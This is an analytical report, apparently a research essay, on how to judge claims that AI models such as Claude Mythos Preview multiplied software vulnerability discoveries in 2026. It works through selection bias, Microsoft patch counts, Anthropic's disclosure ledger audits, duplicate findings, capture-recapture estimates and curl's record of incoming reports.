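Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing* (2026), published four days before Anthropic's update, describes a search of more than fifty code repositories but gives no bug count and no baseline. Cloudflare's harness deliberately over-reports, and other agents then try to disprove each finding, merge findings with the same root cause, and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw. The figure of 2,000 could come from several points in that sequence, though probably after some checking, because Anthropic adds that Cloudflare's team considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

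Cloudflare had also been searching for vulnerabilities with AI since the previous year, so its "before" period already included AI. When it ran other leading models through the same harness, they found "a fair number" of the same bugs, though they usually failed to combine the bugs into a working attack. Mythos Preview's uplift over those models must therefore be smaller than 2,000 bugs, perhaps much smaller.

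### The Palo Alto Networks release

Palo Alto Networks' figures are easier to check because the company publishes security advisories every month. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 26 CVEs, covering 75 issues, in the May release, compared with usually fewer than 5 CVEs a month. The fivefold rise comes from this comparison of CVEs. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the 75 issues with a usual 5 to 10 vulnerabilities a month, while SecurityWeek compares the 26 advisories with a usual 5 to 10. Depending on the comparison, the May release was 2.6 to 15 times the usual volume.

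The highest multiples probably mix counts of issues with counts of CVEs. CVEs in the May release covered about three issues each on average. If that was also true in earlier months, the number of issues rose by the same factor as the number of CVEs.

A blog post by flyingpenguin (2026) compares the announcement with the company's public advisory feed. The feed listed 23 CVEs for that day, plus a bulletin about browser fixes from another supplier. Palo Alto Networks rated three of these 24 entries high and none critical. Three of the 23 CVEs were in a product line acquired with CyberArk, whose vulnerabilities Palo Alto Networks said it had excluded. Without those three, the remaining 20 are still at least four times the usual number. The post is hostile to the whole project, but anyone can repeat its count.

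It is harder to say what produced the fivefold figure. The release followed the company's first full scan of over 130 products, so it included a backlog of old bugs, much as Firefox's April release did. The company used OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Opus 4.7 as well as Mythos Preview, and it attributes most, but not all, of the findings to AI. Axios also reports that some of the flaws might not have warranted disclosure on their own and became serious only when the models combined them. Although the fivefold figure fairly describes this release, it is therefore a poor estimate of the uplift from any one model.

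### Who decides what readers see

Publication selection can occur at several stages of a pooled report. Anthropic chose whom to invite, and organizations with important software tend to have strong security teams. An organization that doubted it could handle the findings had a reason to decline. Partners with dull results had little reason to volunteer them, and those with striking results may not have been free to discuss them. Anthropic then chose which of the remaining statements to publish.

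The people making these choices had interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells AI models, and Palo Alto Networks recommends its own products in the same post that announces its results. flyingpenguin points out that Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that restricting a dangerous model can be both responsible and commercially useful for Anthropic and for the security vendors with early access. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the refusal to release details "a big problem". These interests make good results more likely than bad ones to have reached the public, though they don't mean that anybody invented a number.

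Anthropic's choice of quotations can be checked against the source in one case. Anthropic quotes Microsoft's expectation, from *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), that its patch releases will "continue trending larger for some time". In the same note, Microsoft adds that the growth is "not driven by any one model or any one change" and credits several years of better automation, more outside researchers and wider use of AI. Anthropic accurately presents the quotation as part of a general trend, but people who read only Anthropic's update would probably give Mythos Preview more credit than Microsoft did.

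### How much selection can inflate a figure

A hypothetical program gives an AI system to 50 organizations. Each has a true ratio of bugs found after adoption to bugs found before. The median ratio is 2, and the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about two thirds of the organizations have ratios between 0.9 and 4.5. Only those with a ratio above 5 publish. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and φ for its density:

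share above 5 = 1 − Φ(ln(5/2) / 0.8) = 1 − Φ(1.145) ≈ 0.126
number publishing = 50 × 0.126 ≈ 6
mean log ratio of publishers = ln 2 + 0.8 × φ(1.145) / 0.126 ≈ 2.01
geometric mean of publishers = e^2.01 ≈ 7.4

The six organizations that published their figures report a typical rise of more than sevenfold in bugs found, while the typical participant among all 50 saw a doubling. Every published ratio is accurate, but about ten of the 50 found fewer bugs than before, and none of them published.

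The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the median partner's ratio from the claim that "several" partners were above tenfold. If "several" means three to five out of 50 and the spread matches the example, the median would be about 2.9 to 3.6. With a wider spread, a log standard deviation of 1.2, it would be only 1.5 to 2.1. These are guesses about a distribution nobody outside has seen, and they would be too low if other partners passed tenfold without telling Anthropic. Still, the claim is compatible with a typical partner finding two or three times as many bugs as before.

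It is very useful to know how many organizations could have published. If the median ratio in the example had been 1, with the same spread, only about one organization in 50 would have passed the threshold of 5. Six publishers would therefore be strong evidence that the typical organization had improved, even though their average badly overstates the improvement. Six success stories from the thousands of companies that use AI would be much weaker evidence, because that many could occur by chance.

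### Early adopters differ from later ones

Even if all 50 partners published everything, their results might not apply to other organizations. Site selection bias arises when the places that adopt or evaluate a program first benefit either more or less from it than later ones would.

The best measurement of site selection bias comes from household energy. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a program in which the company Opower mailed households tips for saving energy and a comparison of their energy use with their neighbors'. Opower ran 111 randomized trials with 58 electric utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Because each trial had its own randomized control group, the estimate for each site was sound, and differences between early and late sites reflected real differences in the effect.

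In experiments at the first ten sites, the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7%, compared with an average of 1.26% at the next 101. Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the later results by two methods. Even after adjusting for things like electric heating and house size, the predictions were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or roughly a third and a half of the true effect.

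Allcott traces the gap to several causes. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities started with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to save, and expanded to others later. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the program worked, and then got smaller effects. These differences could make the early evidence misleading even if nobody hid a bad result.

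Glasswing's first partners may have been unusual in similar ways. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced about 150 more organizations and acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented industries such as power, water and healthcare. A hospital software company with two security engineers can't build a harness like Cloudflare's or fix hundreds of bugs in a month.

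Site selection could also bias the figures downward. Allcott notes that innovative organizations may already have other effective programs, so a new one adds less. Cloudflare's code had already been searched with AI for months before Mythos Preview arrived. Software that nobody has examined closely may contain many more bugs that are easy to find, so later partners could report larger rises in findings, even if they struggle to fix what they find. Publication selection almost certainly inflates the Glasswing figures, but the direction of the site selection bias is unclear.

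### Legitimate reasons for silence

A partner that stays silent may have an excellent result it can't yet discuss. By convention, people who find a vulnerability wait 90 days before disclosing it, or about 45 days after a patch is available, so that users have time to update. Anthropic published its figures 45 days after the project began, so even a bug found on the first day was only halfway through the 90-day wait. Anthropic therefore argues that disclosed vulnerabilities lag behind what its models can find, and it promised more detail once patches were in wide use. The June update came soon afterward and, unsurprisingly, only repeated the total of 10,000.

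The embargo explains less as time passes, since the waiting period for most of the first month's bugs ended over the summer. It also can't justify withholding everything, because a partner could publish its usual monthly number of confirmed vulnerabilities, or the number of engineers it assigned, without telling attackers where any flaw is. Some results may never become public, because a company that fixes a flaw in its internal systems usually has no customers who need to install a patch.

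The pooled reports gain some support from companies outside Anthropic's control. Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) reported that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were fixing near-record numbers of bugs, releasing patches faster, or both. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 prominent organizations, selected to exclude unreliable reporters, not for striking results. These organizations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Their highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview was about 490.

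A rise this large across so many organizations is hard to explain by selective publication or one company's counting rules. But the organizations aren't statistically independent, because they had access to similar models and heard the same warnings. Epoch AI acknowledges that greater interest in looking for bugs may account for part of the spike. Their similar increases are good evidence that something common to the industry raised the number of disclosed flaws, and AI is the obvious candidate. They don't show how much of the rise came from Mythos Preview rather than its competitors, or from better models rather than harder searching.

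### Microsoft's monthly patches

A series that a company publishes every month, whatever the result, avoids publication selection. Microsoft releases security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday, and keeps a public database of them. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), from a small technology news site, counts the flaws to which Microsoft itself assigned a CVE, by the month each first appeared. The ratios below are calculated from its counts.

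| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio | Rated critical in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 165 | 124 | 0.8 | 17 |
| February | 66 | 61 | 0.9 | 7 |
| March | 65 | 97 | 1.5 | 19 |
| April | 132 | 181 | 1.4 | 23 |
| May | 80 | 162 | 2.0 | 46 |
| June | 72 | 220 | 3.1 | 48 |
| July | 137 | 662 | 4.8 | 78 |
| August | 116 | 457 | 3.9 | 84 |
| September | 94 | 998 | 10.6 | 132 |
| October | 180 | 1,475 | 8.2 | 94 |
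| November | 71 | 1,115 | 15.7 | 80 |
| Total | 1,178 | 5,552 | 4.7 | 628 |

In May, when several Glasswing partners were reporting rises of more than tenfold, Microsoft's count had only doubled from a year earlier. Applying the partners' figure to Microsoft that month would have overestimated its rise by a factor of five. From September to November, Microsoft published 3,588 flaws, 10.4 times as many as in the same months of 2025. The partners' reports were unrepresentative in May, but they were a good guide to the rise that at least one very large software maker would see later. The delay was probably due partly to the usual lag between finding a bug and shipping a fix, and partly to the time it took for better models and tools to arrive.

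A full series also shows how much the choice of month matters. Microsoft published fewer flaws in November than in October, but November's ratio is nearly twice as high because November 2025 was a quiet month. A company that picked its own comparison could have announced either an 8-fold or a 16-fold rise, depending on which of these two consecutive months it chose.

Outside counts of the same release vary, but not enough to change the conclusion. For November's Patch Tuesday, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) gives 1,093 flaws, and *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives 1,235, or 13% more. Including or excluding browser flaws makes a bigger difference. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), which buys and reports vulnerabilities, counted 621 new Microsoft CVEs in July and left out about 480 in Microsoft's Edge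 browser and Chromium, the Google-led software that Edge is built on. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had stopped listing Chromium CVEs individually because there were so many. A total that included them in 2025 but not afterward would understate the rise. KBY Technologies avoids this by excluding them from both years.

The regular series is still a before-and-after comparison. CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge* quotes an April statement from a Microsoft spokesperson that the month's large release did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries. By May, Microsoft was finding a greater share of the flaws itself, many of them with a new harness that uses several AI models. It had also expanded its capacity to check reports, and outside researchers were using AI too. By November, Krebs reports, Microsoft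 was crediting AI for the volume of fixes. That explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but the monthly counts can't show how many of the extra flaws Microsoft would have found with its old tools and the larger staff effort.

A looser reporting threshold could also have contributed. Microsoft wrote in May that it wasn't changing its criteria for when a flaw needs a fix, but it left room to change them later, and the largest increases came after that. The share of flaws rated critical fell from 19% in the first half of 2026 to 8.5% from September to November, as it would if Microsoft had started counting more minor flaws or if a broader search had found more of them. But the threshold can't explain most of the rise, since critical flaws also increased, from about 14 a month in 2025 to an average of 102 a month that autumn.

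Attacks haven't followed the same trend. Microsoft marked 21 flaws in its products from January to November 2026 as exploited, compared with 23 a year earlier. KBY Technologies also found that the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities gained 41 Microsoft entries over those months, up from 38. Satnam Narang, a researcher at the security company Tenable, told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was "creating larger haystacks" without finding more needles.

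That may be too harsh, because some of the extra fixes may have prevented attacks, and neither count includes prevented attacks. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative warns in Otto (2026), *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, against reading the low number of previously unknown flaws under attack as a decline in exploitation. He argues that AI is better at working out an attack from a published patch than at finding new bugs in closed-source software. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, cautions that evidence of exploitation often emerges well after disclosure, so the counts for recent months may also rise.

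## From findings to confirmed, distinct vulnerabilities

Most software makers publish only a final total, so outsiders can't tell how many findings an AI system produced, how many were wrong, or how many are still unchecked. Anthropic has published those intermediate numbers for one scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. Many of these projects depend on volunteer maintainers to fix their code.

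### The scan in May 2026

By May 22 the model had produced 23,019 findings. Anthropic sent some of them to six outside security firms, which tried to reproduce each flaw and re-rated its severity. The published breakdown tracks the findings that the model rated high or critical.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
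| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most of the drop from 6,202 findings to 75 comes from the 4,450 that reviewers hadn't yet looked at, not from a high failure rate. Of the 1,752 they had assessed, 165 were wrong, 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them, and 1,094 were real and as serious as rated.

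The last two rows also don't follow directly from the ones above. The 530 includes 175 findings that Anthropic sent without review because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic used the model's own severity ratings for these. Excluding them, it had reported about 355 reviewed flaws, roughly a third as many as reviewers had confirmed.

Many maintainers had had only a few weeks to respond with patches, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs that already have patches, so it will rise as the slower patches are finished.

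### Projecting from the cases already checked

Anthropic estimated that the scan had already turned up nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. The calculation applies the 62.4% confirmation rate to all 6,202 findings, which assumes that the unassessed findings are as good as the assessed ones:

1,094 + 4,450 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

If reviewers confirmed the rest at half that rate, the total would be about 2,480:

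1,094 + 4,450 × 0.312 ≈ 2,480

The way findings were selected for review adds much more uncertainty to the projection than chance does. If the 1,752 reviewed findings had been a random sample, the margin of error would be only about 100 vulnerabilities either way. But Anthropic says it prioritized critical and high-severity findings, and within that group reviewers may have started with the clearest cases, in which case a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. If they instead started with the most important projects, where earlier searches had left fewer obvious flaws, the share could be larger. Reviewing a random 200 of the remaining findings would have given an estimate of the total accurate to within about 300.

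### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a code computed from the details of the finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they produce the same code. This prevents Anthropic from changing a finding afterward without detection, but it can still decide which findings to enter.

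Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, audited the ledger for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 2,736 of them, of which 202 had been fixed, 245 withdrawn and 2 marked as duplicates. Nearly all the other listed findings were with maintainers, awaiting a fix. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

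Because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixes, Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because not all withdrawn entries are false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry may be withdrawn because the finding was retracted or the flaw was already known, but also because someone edited the details of a valid finding. Any edit produces a new hash and a new entry. Anthropic's totals don't show how many of the 245 withdrawals were false alarms.

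Anthropic can withdraw an entry in a day, but a fix requires a maintainer to read the report, write a patch and release it. Early in a program, withdrawals will therefore be overrepresented among the entries with a final status, even if maintainers eventually fix most of the flaws. The early fixes are also unrepresentative, because they come disproportionately from projects with active maintainers and from bugs that are easy to fix.

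Garrity is right, however, that the 91.4% is easy to misread. Anthropic's "true positive rate" counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. It also covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed. Maintainers therefore can't use this rate to tell how many incoming reports will lead to a useful patch.

VulnCheck sells help with deciding which vulnerabilities matter, and its audit ends with an invitation to try its product, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a flood of unimportant findings. But VulnCheck also calls AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws. Its interpretation deserves more suspicion than its counts, which anyone can repeat from the public ledger.

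### The ledger in November

The newest figures come from the November 2 update of Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) compares several of them with the August 26 version that Garrity audited.

| Measure | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by the models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 5,008 | 6,376 |
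| Judged real | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the number of fixes rose by just 15 in two months, and Poireault (2026) repeats the figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. But the dashboard shows 208 additional patches over the same period. The ledger probably records fixes late because of the usual 45-day wait after a patch. Outsiders can't yet check most of the 629 patches. Still, VulnCheck's own tracking has found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

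In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers, or 6%. By the dashboard's later count, maintainers had patched 12% of 5,087 reported flaws.

The share of reviewed findings judged real rose from 91.4% to 94.2%, but greater model accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Reviewed findings increased by 1,368, while those judged real increased by 1,433. Even if every newly reviewed finding had been real, the second increase couldn't have exceeded the first, so Anthropic must have reclassified at least 65 older findings or removed them from the count. That may have been a legitimate correction, but it makes the two percentages a poor measure of progress.

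Review is also falling further behind. Between the two dates, the models produced 11,813 new findings, nearly nine for every one the firms reviewed. At that rate of review, the firms would need more than four years to get through the 31,590 still waiting, even if the models stopped searching. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges this bottleneck and announces a scanner that sends findings directly to maintainers.

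When flaws are reported directly, maintainers have to check the reports themselves. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 (63%) had gone straight from Anthropic to maintainers, without the firms' review. The 94.2% figure is therefore of little use for judging the reports that most maintainers were getting. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected more than half of one such batch.

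### Disagreement about severity

The model also tends to rate flaws as more serious than people do. Garrity's September audit found that, among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

These findings aren't a random sample. Maintainers usually record a severity when they publish an advisory, so the comparison leaves out flaws they hadn't reached and flaws they fixed without an announcement. The maintainers' rating isn't necessarily correct either. They know better than the model how people use their software, but they may prefer not to announce a critical flaw in it. Anthropic points out that projects apply their own rules, so one project can rate a bug critical when another would rate it low-severity. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, had already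 criticized the ledger for omitting the components of a standard severity score, such as how much access an attacker needs. With those components, readers could see where the model and the maintainers disagree.

Two other comparisons suggest that the model's ratings are too high, though by varying amounts. In May, the outside firms agreed that 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws (69%) were high or critical. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a later test of three models by the security vendor Echo, in which 31 of 55 findings rated high or critical (56%) kept a high rating after validation. Echo rated one flaw in a popular software package low after testing it, whereas one model had rated it critical, another had rated it high, and the third had dismissed it as documented behavior.

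A table on Anthropic's November dashboard seems to contradict this. It compares the model's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and the firms agreed with 1,373 (96%) of the model's 1,430 high or critical ratings. But the table covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws, so a finding that a firm has downgraded to low may take much longer to enter the ledger. The table could therefore omit many disagreements. The models may also have improved since May, but a comparison that selects findings partly by their final rating can't show by how much.

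### Why several searchers report the same bug

Somebody else may already have found a confirmed vulnerability. With AI this happens partly because many people point the same few models at the same popular software. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), slides for an October talk by the leader of the curl project, attributes duplicates to more than one person running the same tools. There are also more people searching. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, reports that public credits for finding flaws went to 2.6 times as many people, most of them first-time finders. Few of those records name the tool, so the share due to AI is unknown.

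Some bugs are also much easier for a model to find than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security vendor Snyk, ran the same search five times with each of several model configurations. When a model found a bug that Snyk's own scanner had flagged, the bug appeared in all five runs 85% of the time. Nearly half of the models' other findings appeared in only one run. Two people using the same model will therefore tend to report the same easy bugs, plus a more random set of others.

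Different models' findings overlap less. Echo gave its three models the same code, search method and validation process, and after removing repeats and false positives it had 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six public bugs linked to Mythos Preview and gave each of three other models three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

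Duplicates can be common even when any two searches overlap little, because many searches target a popular project. If each search has only a 5% chance of finding a particular bug, the chance that at least one of 50 independent searches finds it is 92%. *HoF-Bench* (2026) shows the same effect with real flaws. It tested ten cheap models on 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had originally discovered. No single run found most of them, but repeated runs together did, and spreading the runs across different models helped further.

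### Delay and double counting

The longer an organization holds a finding, the more time others have to make the same discovery. If other searchers find a given bug at a constant rate λ per month, the chance that someone has found it after t months is

1 − e^(−λt)

At a hypothetical rate of 0.05 a month, the chance is 14% after three months. If the rate triples, the chance is 14% after one month and 36% after three.

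Estimates from before these AI systems suggested that rediscovery was fairly uncommon. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and estimated that people independently discovered 15% to 20% of them at least twice within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organization RAND studied a private collection of attack tools and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Part of the gap probably comes from the samples, since people stockpile flaws partly because they think nobody else will find them.

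There is no comparable estimate for 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no number. In response, the company will cut the time it gives maintainers before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. In the model above, going from 90 days to 30 would offset a tripling of the rediscovery rate. However, this period starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so shortening it does not reduce the risk of rediscovery for a finding that spends a year waiting for review.

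The 18 flaws patched before Anthropic reported them show how such a delay reduces uplift. Anthropic's reports can't have caused those patches, so their uplift in fixes was zero, although the findings are still good evidence of capability. Garrity also describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. If a rival would have reported a bug a month later, the uplift is one month of earlier protection, but the bug would still add one to a count of fixed bugs.

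The November ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, up from 2 in August. Anthropic defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase does not show that other people found and fixed bugs while Anthropic waited, though VulnCheck reads it as confirming its warning that they would. The increase partly reflects a new label, since Anthropic had labeled the two August entries "merged", and a cleanup of old records. Anthropic says it found many repeats among the findings it had already reported and stopped counting them.

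Someone still had to spend time recognizing each of these repeats. In October, according to Poireault, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. By November, its count of direct reports was 3,225. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates. If both figures cover the same reports, roughly a third of the reports sent directly to maintainers were repeats or withdrawn findings.

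Adding up results from several organizations creates duplicates that no single organization can see. Two companies may both find a flaw in an open-source library they both use, and a pooled total such as the one for Glasswing's partners would count it twice unless someone compared the underlying reports. As a rough guide to the size of the error, the three models' separate totals in Echo's data add up to 143 issues (100 found by one model, 20 by two and one by all three), 18% more than the 121 distinct ones. With 50 organizations searching the same shared code, the overcount could be much larger.

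Uplifts don't sum across organizations either. Suppose two companies each find the same bug with AI, and neither would have found it otherwise. If only one company lost its AI system, the other would still find the bug, so each company's separate uplift is zero. But their combined uplift is one bug, because nobody would have found it if both had lacked AI.

### Estimating how many bugs remain

The overlap between two searches also gives an estimate of how many bugs both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

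Suppose one search finds 60 bugs and a second finds 40, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first search's 60 bugs, or 20%. If it also finds 20% of bugs in general, its 40 bugs are a fifth of the total, which must be 200:

estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the two searches found 88 distinct bugs (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 remain.

This works only if finding a bug in one search doesn't make it any more likely to turn up in the other. Searchers who favor the same easy bugs break that assumption. Suppose the program really has 320 bugs. Twenty are easy, and the first search finds each of these with a probability of 75% and the second with 50%. The other 300 are hard, and the probabilities are 15% and 10%. The expected results are

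first search: 20 × 0.75 + 300 × 0.15 = 60
second search: 20 × 0.50 + 300 × 0.10 = 40
in common: 20 × 0.75 × 0.50 + 300 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 12

These figures are the same as before, so the estimate is again 200, although the true number is 320. The easy bugs are only a sixteenth of the total but make up more than half of the overlap, so they make the second search look more thorough than it is.

The error can be extreme when both searches use the same model. Two runs that find 100 bugs each and share 90 give an estimate of 111, whether the program contains 120 bugs in total or has another 10,000 that the model can't find. The results of *PROBE* (2026), a study of bug finding by coding agents, fit a stable core of bugs that the agents find easily, plus an unlimited supply of rare ones. If that is right, no two searches can reveal a final total, and the estimate mostly reflects the core.

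Searchers with different specialties produce the opposite error. If one mostly finds memory bugs and the other mostly finds logic bugs, they will find few of the same bugs, even if together they find nearly all of them, and the estimate will be too high.

Echo's results give a rough example with three searches. If each model independently had a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue, a total of about 287 issues would produce roughly 100 found by one model, 20 found by two and one found by all three, close to Echo's actual counts of 100, 20 and 1. None of the models would have found the remaining 166 or so. The close fit doesn't prove the assumptions. Mythos found more valid issues than the other two models, so their chances weren't equal. The estimate would be too high if false positives survived validation, since they would mostly appear in the single-model group, and too low if the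 models shared a preference for easy bugs. Still, the calculation makes it doubtful that three leading models, run once each, had found nearly all the flaws in those projects.

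## Records kept by those who receive the reports

Anthropic's ledger covers only what Anthropic's own models found. The maintainers of a program see reports from everyone who searches it for flaws, including the wrong reports, so they know what share are correct. The most detailed public record of this kind comes from curl, the data-transfer tool, whose library runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes the incoming reports in blog posts and weekly emails. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he explains that the project wants every report, right or wrong, made public once the team has dealt with it.

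curl also changed its rules for accepting reports several times in 2026. Its counts therefore show the effect of the rules as well as the effect of AI.

### From slop to real vulnerabilities

Most outsiders send curl their reports through HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports for many organizations. In earlier years, a little over 15% of those reports were real vulnerabilities, but Stenberg writes that the share fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed "AI slop", meaning reports that a language model had largely made up. One example in his October slides names a function that doesn't exist and describes a crash that never happened.

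| Period | Rules | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Bounty, HackerOne | 3 to 4 a week by September | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No bounty, GitHub | Fewer, no figure | No figure |
| March to June 2026 | No bounty, HackerOne | More than 1 a day | 15–16% in April |
| July 2026 | Closed | About zero | None |
| First week of August 2026 | Reopened | 7 | 1 of 7 |
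| Mid-October 2026 | Unchanged | About 10 a day | No figure |
| From October 26, 2026 | Minor flaws reported in public | 45 in one batch | 5 of 45 |

The September 2025 figure comes from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The pace of reports then picked up. The counts in his emails of December 13, 20 and 27, 2025 add up to 27 HackerOne reports in three weeks, and the team confirmed two of them.

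In late May 2026, Stenberg put the rate at double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Multiplying the number of reports by the share confirmed gives a rough index of real vulnerabilities, with 2024's report volume set to 1:

2024: 1 × 15% = 0.15
2025: 2.25 × 5% ≈ 0.11
spring 2026: 4.5 × 15.5% ≈ 0.70

From 2025 to 2026 the number of reports doubled, but the number of real vulnerabilities among them rose about sixfold, so report volume alone would miss most of the change. From 2024 to 2026 both numbers rose about four and a half times. The confirmation rate was therefore about the same in 2024 and 2026, and looking only at that rate would miss the increase.

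The 2025 rate also leaves out some of the real discoveries made with AI, because it doesn't cover reports sent by email. In the week when curl confirmed none of its twelve HackerOne reports, it also received good reports, some of them by email, and registered a new CVE. People had used AI-powered tools to find all three of the CVEs already waiting for that release, so AI was producing real discoveries in the same month as junk.

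The number of vulnerabilities in each release depends on how long curl took to prepare it:

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since previous release | CVEs | CVEs per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | April 29 | 49 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8.21.0 | June 24 | 56 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 8.22.0 | September 2 | 70 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 8.23.0 | October 14 | 42 | 22 | 3.7 |

Stenberg (2026) announced the October figure a week before the release. The apparent lull in September covers 70 days, and curl refused reports for 33 of them. Over the other 37 days, the rate was 1.9 a week, not far below June's.

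By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In April Stenberg had expected close to 50 for the whole year, and in an email on June 12 he raised that to more than 70. Most of the vulnerabilities were minor. Of the 18 in June, Stenberg lists four as medium severity and 14 as low.

### Ending the bounty

On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved its intake from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports fell, but in an email on February 12, Stenberg declined to say why, because either change could have caused the drop.

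The next change helped to separate them. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne but still paid nothing, and reports climbed to about twice the 2025 rate, so losing the money clearly hadn't put people off for good. Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone asked what curl had done in March to get so much better reports.

That isn't quite right, because curl had dropped the bounty a month earlier. Ending payments could have raised the confirmation rate by driving away people who sent guesses in the hope of a reward, but it can't easily explain the rise in the number of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg also asked other projects on social media whether they saw the same trend, and more than twenty said they did, according to his email of April 11, 2026. He calls the poll totally unscientific, and projects with nothing to report had less reason to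 answer. Still, most of those projects presumably hadn't just cancelled a bounty, so the most likely cause is better tools and more people using them.

The record can't show how many of these flaws people would have found without AI. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) says that every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. That leaves no unassisted reports from the same months to compare them with.

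### The July pause

curl's maintainers were worn out by June, so they closed the HackerOne form on July 1 and reopened it on August 3. Stenberg remembers one report arriving at his private address in that time, and he ignored it. Reports fell from more than one a day to about zero, although no AI system had become any worse at finding bugs. Stenberg also sits on the security teams of a few projects that stayed open, and there the flood had "not really slowed down".

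A rule about accepting reports can by itself reduce a count to zero. If someone had used curl's intake to track what AI can do, the ability would have seemed to disappear in July and return in August.

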